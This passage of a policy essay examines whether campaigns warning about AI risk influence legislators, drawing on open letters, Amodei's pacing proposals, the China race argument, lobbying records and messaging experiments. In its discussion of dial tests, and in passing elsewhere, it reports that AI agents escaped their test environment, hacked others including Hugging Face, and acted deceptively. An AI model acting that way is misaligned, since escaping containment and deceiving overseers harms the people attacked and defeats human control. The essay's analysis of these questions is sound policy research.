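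However, the same law can often address both present harms and the risk of losing control of AI. The pause letter also asked for audits, liability for harm and watermarks on AI-generated content, which would help people harmed by deepfakes today. Most of the signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec were more worried about such harms than about extinction. The Hugging Face attack fits both categories, since it was a real intrusion and a small loss of control.

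The more drastic the campaigners' demands, the less they overlap with the needs of people AI already harms. An incident-reporting rule covers a biased hiring tool if the legislator drafts it broadly, but a ban on superintelligence does not help an applicant the tool rejected. Campaigners who want a ban are asking for legislators' time that other people also need, and they have to argue that the danger they warn about justifies it.

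### Alarms that have not come true

Since the pause letter, companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and none has wiped out humanity. Even Amodei now thinks that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) describes, he also complained that much of the talk of doom in 2023 and 2024 was exaggerated and sounded like religion or science fiction.

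How much these quiet years should reassure a legislator depends on what the warnings predicted. Suppose that she gave the danger a 10 percent chance of being real in 2023. If the campaigners had said that a real danger would cause a catastrophe by 2026 with probability 0.9, the absence of one should lower her estimate a great deal:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.011$$

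If they had put that probability at only 0.05, her estimate should hardly move:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.095$$

The best-known letters of 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe, so their signatories can't be accused of having been wrong or claim to have been right. Amodei's botnet forecast does have a date, and a legislator can check it in September 2027. But he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so he wouldn't be refuted if no takeover had happened by then.

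Amodei also overlooks legislators in his argument against an early pause. Even if researchers had nothing useful to study in 2023, governments could have used a six-month pause to draft laws and hire inspectors, though they might not have done so.

### Handing the lead to China

Someone who believes every warning about AI can still oppose limits because of China. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies, which Congress can't regulate, may build the dangerous system anyway. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this argument on CNN on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay. According to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, he had no objection to the companies choosing to slow down, but said that with a moratorium "China will overlap us".

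Most campaigners reply that they want an international agreement, and the employees accept in their letter that no country will slow down alone. Amodei would try to slow American companies and hold China back at the same time. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for America to lose its lead through the slowdown. He also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony, a poor start to a negotiation.

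The New Indian Express tests the plan against a mathematical model of a two-player race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter. In one version, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat, a problem inspections could solve. In another, the leader pauses while the trailing side races to catch up, which is what Johnson fears. The trailing side stops racing if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it badly. A shortage of chips doesn't have the same effect. By that reasoning, sharing evidence of incidents with Beijing would do more good than export controls, but Amodei's essay discusses it far less.

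Compliance with limits on AI is also difficult to check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

The China objection is strong against a unilateral pause but weak against transparency rules, because its strength depends on how long a rule would delay American companies. Suppose they are nine months ahead of Chinese companies. A duty to report accidents would use up almost none of that lead. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve its successors. If each wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, and China didn't slow down, the lead would be gone after three generations of models. A one-year pause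 by the United States alone would be longer than the entire lead.

### A rival letter in the same week

On 24 July 2026, four days before the employees' letter, a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories wanted Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, modify and run. They argued that openness may be one of the best routes to safety because it lets many outside researchers look for flaws. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 by 2 August.

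The open-weights letter lists organisations, so it shows what their managements were willing to endorse. OpenAI, Google and Meta are all on it, and 583 of the 1,134 people on the employees' letter at its launch worked for one of those three companies. A legislator who received both letters could still easily have concluded that the experts disagree and that she should wait.

The two letters also deal mostly with different questions. The open-weights letter is about who should have access to advanced models, and the employees' letter is about how fast AI should be allowed to improve itself. The open-weights letter mentions "self-improving models" once, as something businesses could own and profit from. It doesn't discuss the danger the employees described, so it doesn't rebut their letter.

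Releasing a model's weights conflicts with the power to withdraw a dangerous model. The companies concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. A government could order OpenAI to switch off a model on its own servers, but it couldn't recall a released model from a hundred thousand private computers. A legislator who wants that power has to decide whether developers may release the weights of the most capable models at all.

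A legislator can learn little about the right answer from most of the signatures, because the companies' financial interests would predict them. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign, though it said three days later that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. OpenAI's signature is a little more informative, since open models compete with its main products. But OpenAI signed late, and signing didn't commit it to do anything.

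Experts disagree about the size of the danger, and an honest campaigner should say so, but the disagreement shouldn't reassure a legislator. If half of the experts she trusts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other half at zero, and she can't tell which half knows better, her own estimate should be 5 percent. Few legislators would ignore a risk that high if it were the chance of a bridge collapsing.

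### What a chief executive has to gain

On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with permission under antitrust law, and wanted governments to seek an agreement with China.

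Some readers took this as a statement against interest, but others pointed to what Anthropic stood to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the pace of development favors whichever company is ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups couldn't. The economist George Stigler had argued decades earlier that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Some of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed suspected executives like Amodei of advertising.

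These motives can coexist, and nobody can observe them directly. But each would lead an executive to behave somewhat differently.

| What to check | If he is warning against his interest | If he wants to burden smaller rivals | If he is advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he want such rules when his company was behind? | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Whom would the rules cost most? | The leading companies, including his own | Small companies | Nobody, because the proposal is vague |
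| Does he want protection from lawsuits or state laws in return? | No | Probably | It hardly matters |
| Does his company obey the rules before they are law? | Yes, even when it is expensive | Where it is cheap | In announcements |
| What does he do after the share sale? | Continues | Continues | Loses interest |

Amodei's record is reasonably good on the first of these tests. In 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company, he asked a Senate committee for mandatory testing and auditing. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha also points out that Amodei held this position when OpenAI was clearly ahead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois.

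The evidence about small companies is mixed. Lawfare notes that some bills should spare start-ups because they apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that start-ups dispute this. A large customer might, for example, demand the same audits from every supplier. Amodei also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He presents this as a security measure against China, but it would also protect Anthropic's products from cheap imitations.

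*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with mandatory tests and limits on AI self-improvement. Amodei would let states pass stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the law. A company seeking legal protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. But he still wants rival companies to be allowed to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026).

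Anthropic already follows some of the rules it proposes, but not all of them in full. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But it plans to test a wait of only 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also reports that smaller-scale research continues during the training delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who wants much stronger limits, judges that Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

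Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling its shares on 19 November. If Amodei had only been advertising the sale, he would have had little reason to publish a longer and more detailed demand for regulation eleven days later. A cynic can answer that he announced the delay only once he had the investors' money, and that a share price still matters after the sale.

These facts make pure advertising the least likely explanation, but they don't settle whether Amodei also hopes to keep Anthropic ahead of its competitors. A legislator can take the warning seriously without accepting his remedy, and can write the exemptions for small companies herself.

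### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler objection when the employees' letter appeared, as quoted in The Next Web: "It is their company. They could just stop." David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told the executives much the same in September. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he supported their slowing down but wanted them to "stop pretending" that they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic. A damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits.

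The executives' best reply is that they are in what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but could lose customers and staff by slowing down alone. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might also prevent them from coordinating a pause.

That explains why a company would not stop for two years on its own, but it doesn't excuse the company from taking smaller steps, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. Sacks's remark about lawsuits also helps the campaigners, perhaps more than he intended, because if the companies face that much liability, their products must be capable of serious harm.

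### Three dismissals, three reasons

In Ireland on 13 September, President Trump blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that wouldn't happen and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

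Trump seems to have meant the question as mockery, but taken literally it supports the executives. If the rules really could ruin them, they are arguing against their own interest by asking for the rules, which makes them more believable. Stigler's theory gives sceptics a better argument, that the rules would not ruin the executives at all, but Trump could not use it without giving up his claim about bankruptcy.

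Johnson disputed the remedy but barely addressed the warning. He wanted the companies to make their own systems safer and work with Congress to find a balance. Evidence about rogue agents is unlikely to change his mind much, since he already accepts that somebody has to make the models safe. A campaigner would do better to show him how inspectors could verify an agreement with China, or to show him a rule that would delay American companies very little.

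Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave legislators a reason not to act. He argued on 15 September that every company already has reason to be careful, because customers won't use agents that disobey them and companies pay when their products cause harm. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

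This works for harms that customers notice and that a company can afford to pay for. It works badly for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because shareholders lose the same amount whether the damage is twice the company's value or a hundred times it. Liability also comes after the harm. Weeks earlier Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle US states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. If the claims were true, the prospect of such lawsuits had not prevented the harm.

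Zuckerberg also has an interest in the outcome. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, places his position close to that of Jensen Huang, who said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" and whose company, Nvidia, sells them chips. A legislator who discounts Amodei because of Anthropic's shares should discount Zuckerberg and Huang too.

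### Who pays and who gets the meeting

In October 2023, Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Since many offices have no expert of their own, critics feared that a few donors were choosing the people who would explain AI to Congress.

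Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had also helped to fund AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Neither report shows that a fellow gave slanted advice. Unlike a company, a foundation usually doesn't stand to make money from the resulting law, but it can still prefer applicants who share its fears.

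By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying effort against strict rules, with help from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that such rules would give China the advantage. After months of talks with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, said that his colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots". He called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". The lobbyists may have changed his mind or simply agreed with him. But in July 2026 he moved away from their position, introducing a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

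AI interests have since spent money on elections as well. In Britain, where companies rely more on access, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between industry and ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry had 314 such meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for everyone outside industry combined.

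Despite their ties to ControlAI, the two authors say the figures aren't directly comparable. The 530 meetings were spread across more than 50 organisations in the industry, or roughly ten each, while the other figure is for one small campaign group. ControlAI also spent its time on backbench MPs and peers, and nobody can compare its briefings with the companies' because MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet. A meeting about AI may also concern a new data centre or a training scheme, which has little to do with limits on frontier AI.

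The total may also be too low, since it leaves out meetings with special advisers and informal contacts. The departmental figures are more useful because they compare visitors to the same ministers. They show that ministers responsible for AI hear much more from companies than from anyone else, but they do not show what the companies asked for or whether they got it.

### What campaigners can repair

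If campaigners publish their donors, a legislator can see whether two apparently separate groups share one. The American Conservative reports that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. A legislator should know this before she relies on METR's report about Hugging Face, but none of it shows that the report is wrong. She needs someone else to check METR's evidence to find out whether the report is right.

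Independence is harder to arrange because testing frontier AI takes rare skills, only the companies can give the necessary access, and somebody has to pay the testers. The American Conservative also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract of that size gives an evaluator a reason to please its client. If a government agency chose the evaluators and the companies paid into a common fund, the evaluators would have less reason to please the companies. The agency would still have to find people who had never worked for a leading AI company or taken a grant from a foundation with strong views.

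A specific demand makes self-interest easier to spot. When Amodei asked only for "pacing", nobody could tell how much it would burden Anthropic. Once he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, anyone could compare that with the 14 days his own company had chosen. Specific demands also let start-ups work out what an audit would cost them, and let legislators ask how a delay would affect the lead over China. But a precise bill can still rest on a mistaken forecast, and legislators can't learn from its wording how a system that doesn't yet exist will behave.

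## Whether facts, stories or incidents win a legislator's attention

An office that deletes a campaigner's email never weighs her evidence or motives. Attention is the lowest of the five levels of influence but the easiest to measure, because researchers can send offices different messages and count how many respond to each.

### Six emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, did this with AI policy. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, they worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and sent each one of six messages, chosen at random. Two messages told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as the control, with only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. One message of each pair framed AI in terms of economic and technological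 competition, the other in terms of ethics. The ethical story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, and the competitive story was about the United States and China.

Every email also invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar sign-ups and attendance. They had registered the study in advance, which made it harder to pick a favorable result afterwards.

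Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. (In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff put the gain from stories at 30 percent.) They conclude only that stories work as well as expert information. Legislators in both parties engaged with the ethical messages as much as with the economic ones. This is more encouraging for campaigners than the study of AI tweets, which found no clear link between public talk about ethics and talk in Congress.

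Both gains are relative to the control group, but neither the paper's abstract nor the LSE article gives that group's engagement rate. The table shows what the gains would mean at three invented rates if each kind of email went to 2,400 offices.

| Share of control offices that engage | Control | Expert information | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 24 offices | 31 | 32 |
| 5 percent | 120 offices | 154 | 161 |
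| 20 percent | 480 offices | 614 | 643 |

Telling a story wins the attention of eight more offices nationwide at the lowest rate and 163 more at the highest. The higher figure would be a very good result for a small think tank.

Two other mailings give a rough idea of how often state legislators respond to email, though neither measured clicks. *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 7,000 state legislators received more than 32,000 constituent-style messages. They replied to 17.3 percent of the messages written by people and 15.4 percent of those written by GPT-3, an early language model. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) describes a survey on AI sent to 7,355 state legislators as a follow-up to the 2021 emails. Fewer than 2 in 100 offices took part (129 in total). Offices feel obliged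 to answer constituents but not think tanks, and a click takes much less effort than a survey, so the missing click rate could lie between these figures or outside them.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with both the emails that told stories and the emails that gave expert information. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI did too, which suggests that part of the emails' appeal was novelty that has worn off since 2021.

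### What a click leaves open

A click shows only that someone in the office was curious. An aide can read about Williams's arrest and still advise her boss to vote against restricting facial recognition, and opponents of regulation have good reason to read the other side's arguments. The control email also offered less to click on, so some of the gain may exist only because a fact sheet or a story is more inviting than an organisation's home page.

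Even a persuasive meeting may not change a legislator's vote. Adam Zelizer's earlier experiments found that briefings made state legislators more likely to co-sponsor bills, but *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports null effects from four field experiments in two state legislatures. If lobbying in person can fail, a legislator's click on a link is weak evidence of how they will vote.

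A true anecdote is also evidence, so it would be wrong to conclude that legislators like anecdotes as much as evidence. Williams's arrest shows that the software can lead police to jail an innocent person, but not how often that happens, which an expert could estimate. The experiment gives a campaigner no reason to choose between a true story and a good estimate, so she should use both if she has them.

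Campaigners who warn about superintelligence have a harder task because the catastrophe they fear hasn't happened, so they can't tell legislators the story of it. For years they mostly had forecasts and lists of eminent people who believed them.

### An incident in place of famous names

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave these campaigners a real event to describe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares the reactions of two small audiences, one before the script mentioned the attack and one after. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how much they like what they hear. Engagious ran the first round on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

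The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that warnings about future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering.

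That striking result comes from a weak source. Engagious names no client and gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. The participants were members of the public, and Engagious doesn't say in its summary whether all of them vote. It calls the opposing script's arguments weak, so whoever paid for the work presumably wanted regulation. Besides the incident, other parts of the script changed between the rounds. The second version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, which may have disarmed some sceptics, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

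The comparison also provides little evidence about expert letters. Musk, Altman and Amodei run companies that sell AI, so a sceptic could dismiss their warnings as advertising. A script that quoted Geoffrey Hinton or a panel of university scientists might have done better with conservatives, but nobody in these groups heard one.

The participants' views on policy may be more useful to a campaigner. In the first round they supported six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

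- government testing of AI systems
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch"
- tighter export controls on chips
- freedom for states to legislate if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were receptive to particular rules. Liberals liked the rules but doubted that anyone would enforce them. None of the six rules was a pause or a ban.

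The script opened with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy rather than the attack, and only then moved on to rogue agents and future catastrophes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this order in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more effectively than talk of extinction. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. An incident like the one at Hugging Face partly gets round both problems, because the listener only has to picture something that has already happened and killed nobody.

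Unlike these audiences, legislators have staff who follow the news and party leaders who expect loyalty, and they know that a client may have designed a message to persuade them. The tests can suggest how a legislator might explain a vote for incident reporting to her constituents, but they can't show that the same explanation would win her vote.

Incidents don't automatically interest policymakers. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* found that, in the emerging US policy agenda on AI, events that drew notice to social and ethical harms got minimal attention, while economic and geopolitical events got more. Officials often mentioned ethics in general terms but proposed nothing specific. A story about a wrongful arrest could therefore attract clicks from state legislators but have little influence on federal plans. An attack by AI agents on an American company may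 have more influence there because it is easier to treat as a matter of national security.

### A year in which officials changed their minds

Local officials' opinions of AI changed quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. In 2022, officials were almost evenly divided over whether AI's overall effect by 2100 would be good or bad. A year later, 55 percent expected it to be negative and 22 percent positive.

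Officials who had become worried by the second survey might have tried ChatGPT themselves, read about the campaigners' letters or noticed how much people were talking about AI. Campaigners published the pause letter in March 2023 and the statement on extinction risk on 30 May, and the survey ran in May and June. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out influences other than ChatGPT.

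The officials' specific worries give a small clue about what changed their views. In the survey as a whole, 83 percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation, neither of which was the subject of the extinction statement. The pause letter did mention misinformation, so officials who took their opinions from it might also have named that worry. The survey is decent evidence that a burst of public attention can change officials' views within a year, but it offers little evidence about which part of that attention was responsible.

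Most of these officials have little power over frontier AI. Only 30 percent thought they were likely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt they were not well enough informed to do so.

### Whom congressional staff ask first

An official who feels poorly informed has to ask someone. Kirshenbaum interviewed 26 current and former senior congressional staffers in 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones, about where they would look for information on climate change, genetically modified organisms and PFAS, a group of persistent industrial chemicals. She ranked the sources by how often the staffers mentioned them and how favourably:

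1. Party leadership
2. Committee staff
3. The internet
4. Constituents
5. Colleagues on the staff
6. Government resources, such as the Congressional Research Service
7. Industry lobbyists
8. Academic scientists
9. Think tanks
10. Non-governmental organisations

Campaign groups that ask for limits on AI are in the last category, and the scientists who sign their letters are only two places higher. Staffers suspected nonprofits of being "in it for the fundraising dollars", as one Republican put it. Staffers tended to contact lobbyists themselves, because a good lobbyist answers quickly and knows what deal the client would accept, whereas nonprofits usually turned up uninvited to deliver a message.

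One Democratic staffer complained of spending the whole day with visitors who announce a crisis, 95 percent of whom "are not telling the truth". The number is surely an exaggeration, but if only 5 percent of announced crises were real, a signal three times as likely when the crisis is real as when it is not would raise the staffer's estimate that a crisis is real from 5 percent to about 14 percent, by the first section's arithmetic.

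Staffers followed party leaders even when they thought the leaders were wrong. A Democrat described looking for experts who would support the party's position, including some claims that "weren't accurate". Scientists therefore do better to approach a leader's staff than a typical member's office. They were also more likely to be heard when their university was in the member's state.

Kirshenbaum's interviewees mostly gave the same answers for all three subjects, which makes it more likely that the ranking reflects general habits and roughly holds for AI too.

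Some policymakers now also use AI to inform their views. The consultancy Penta surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and Axios reported the results in *AI use surges among policymakers*. Twenty-seven percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which puts AI about level with experts and web searches. Thirty percent of Republicans found it helpful for this purpose, compared with 23 percent of Democrats.

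The survey mixes legislators with officials who don't vote on bills, so the figure for Congress alone could be quite different. The practice has also reached state legislatures. Al Novstrup, a South Dakota state representative, compares AI tools with books, newspapers and internet searches, according to *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026).

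The comparison is fair for most subjects, but on limits to AI, a legislator who asks a chatbot whether the scientists' warning is sound may be consulting a product of one of the companies the scientists want to restrain. The answer won't necessarily favour the company, but she can't easily tell whether it does.

### Who brings evidence, and who gets to testify

Staffers may remember whom they trusted in ways that flatter themselves. Written comments are a better record of the evidence people submit. Before a US agency issues a rule, it must publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies, and extracted the sources each comment cited.

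In comments of the same length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as companies, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Individuals cited 38 percent fewer sources than companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which mostly cited websites. About 42 percent of all research citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, and that share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

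The companies' thin citations count against the fear that they win by overwhelming regulators with technical studies, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues also say that these citations conflict with the companies' own calls for "evidence-based policymaking". That criticism is partly fair, but an engineer who describes how her company tests a model is giving first-hand evidence that needs no footnote, and a bad argument can come with a long list of references.

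Campaigners also cite their own work. Among the commenters whose self-citations the researchers counted, more than half had cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 accounted for 55 percent of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, more than any other type. An agency that checks the sources may find that apparent outside support came from the commenter's own organisation.

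The study leaves out most of what ordinary people sent. The researchers removed 10,452 short comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals. They also removed the near-identical letters of mass campaigns, which earlier research had found to have little measurable influence on final rules. Good evidence doesn't guarantee influence either. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues cite, agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to comments.

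Legislators don't have to consider every submission, and they choose whom to invite to hearings. Tran and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in congressional testimony. If so, companies can have more influence than universities while citing fewer studies, because their executives are there to answer questions.

In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, decided that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and held a series of "AI Insight Forums", the first on 13 September. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that when Schumer announced his plans in June, he cited experts who thought AI might make the world "wholly unrecognizable" within a few years. Their warning had reached the source that Kirshenbaum's staffers consulted first, but without its evidence, so an aide who heard it from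 Schumer would have had to trust both him and the unnamed experts.

### When the messenger acquires a party

Two bills in Colorado suggest that the choice of witnesses can affect how the parties vote. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for a bill on the use of AI in setting insurance prices. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

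A year later, a bill to restrict facial recognition won more Republican support, even though it paused purchases by police and public schools. Six academics testified, all in favour, and only two witnesses opposed the bill. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one.

Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't prove it because the bills differed in other ways. The insurance bill burdened local businesses that use AI, while the second bill mainly threatened the companies that make facial recognition systems. A Republican could also dislike government surveillance without being persuaded by an academic.

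Their survey of state legislators supports the academics' case more directly. Legislators were asked which of seven groups it was important to listen to on AI. Both parties on average ranked academic researchers and think tanks second on ethical and social issues and third on security and economic competition. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

Much of the gap between second out of seven and Kirshenbaum's eighth out of ten arises because the surveys listed different groups. The list of seven left out party leaders, committee staff and colleagues, who took three of the top five places in her ranking. Some of the rest probably comes from who responded, since the 2 percent of legislators who answered a survey from university researchers are likely to think better of universities than those who didn't.

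Academics could have this influence partly because the parties had not yet taken positions on AI. Without a party line to follow, legislators had to judge witnesses by something else, such as expertise. As AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, legislators could judge witnesses by which side their testimony helped. A professor who says that nobody can see inside a system may sound neutral to a Republican, but she may sound like a Democrat if she says that the system discriminates by race, however good her data are. According to Jacobson and colleagues, lobbying also became more coordinated, and debates moved from mild rules to stricter ones.

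Warnings about losing control of AI have an advantage because they describe a new problem, a machine that evades its operators. Jacobson and colleagues expect the parties to cooperate more on a bill that presents AI as a new problem than on one that presents it as making an old dispute worse. But the remedies are less new, and the parties differ on them. In the survey, 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern among local officials, who disagreed by party more about policies than about what AI would do. A campaigner may therefore persuade a Republican of the danger but lose his support by asking for a licensing agency.

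A small addition to an AI law can draw partisan opposition, as it did in Illinois. In 2019 the state passed a bipartisan bill that required employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment had no means of enforcement, but a group of Republicans voted against it.

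A 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called the danger theoretical and the bill a "solution in search of a problem", an objection that campaigners on superintelligence also face. The bill's Republican sponsor then argued that, whatever legislators thought about bias, they should at least be able to see inside the "black box". The bill barely survived its committee, but it passed unanimously after he dropped the bias requirement and kept the one for public access.

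## Whether campaigns changed law between 2023 and 2025

Supporters of the original Idaho bill could have called the final law a victory because of what it contained, or a defeat because of what its sponsor had dropped. Campaigners' claims to have changed the law on AI can be disputed in the same way. Campaigners also face the problem of showing that they caused the change.

### How to test a claim of influence

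*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) describes three ways researchers measure the influence of lobbying. They trace each step from a group's request to the final decision, ask the people involved who was influential, or compare the outcome with what each group wanted. Asking is the easiest, but groups exaggerate their influence to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and politicians like to say that nobody influenced them.

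Comparing outcomes with demands can mislead too. Imagine a scale of AI rules from 0 (none) to 10 (a ban). A campaign demands 10 and the legislature settles on 4. If the legislature would have chosen 3 anyway, the campaign moved the law by one point. If industry lobbyists would otherwise have reduced the result to 0, the campaign moved it by four. The outcome is the same in both cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign.

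Outsiders can still look for evidence that a campaign changed a law. The order of events can rule out some claims, since a draft written before a letter can't have come from it. Legislators' stated reasons are useful, especially if they wrote them down before anyone was claiming credit. Wording copied from a campaign's proposal into a statute is stronger evidence. Comparisons with places that had no campaign are weak for AI, because ChatGPT and the famous letters reached almost everywhere at once.

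Past research gives a rough idea of what to expect. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) found that protest has most influence when legislators are deciding what to discuss, and less once they are writing and passing a bill. Most studies conclude that the movement they examined mattered, but they are mainly case studies of the largest movements, so they don't establish how much movements matter in general. Andrews and Edwards (2004) also count influence on how officials carry out a law, a stage after the five levels in the first section.

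### Washington after the pause letter

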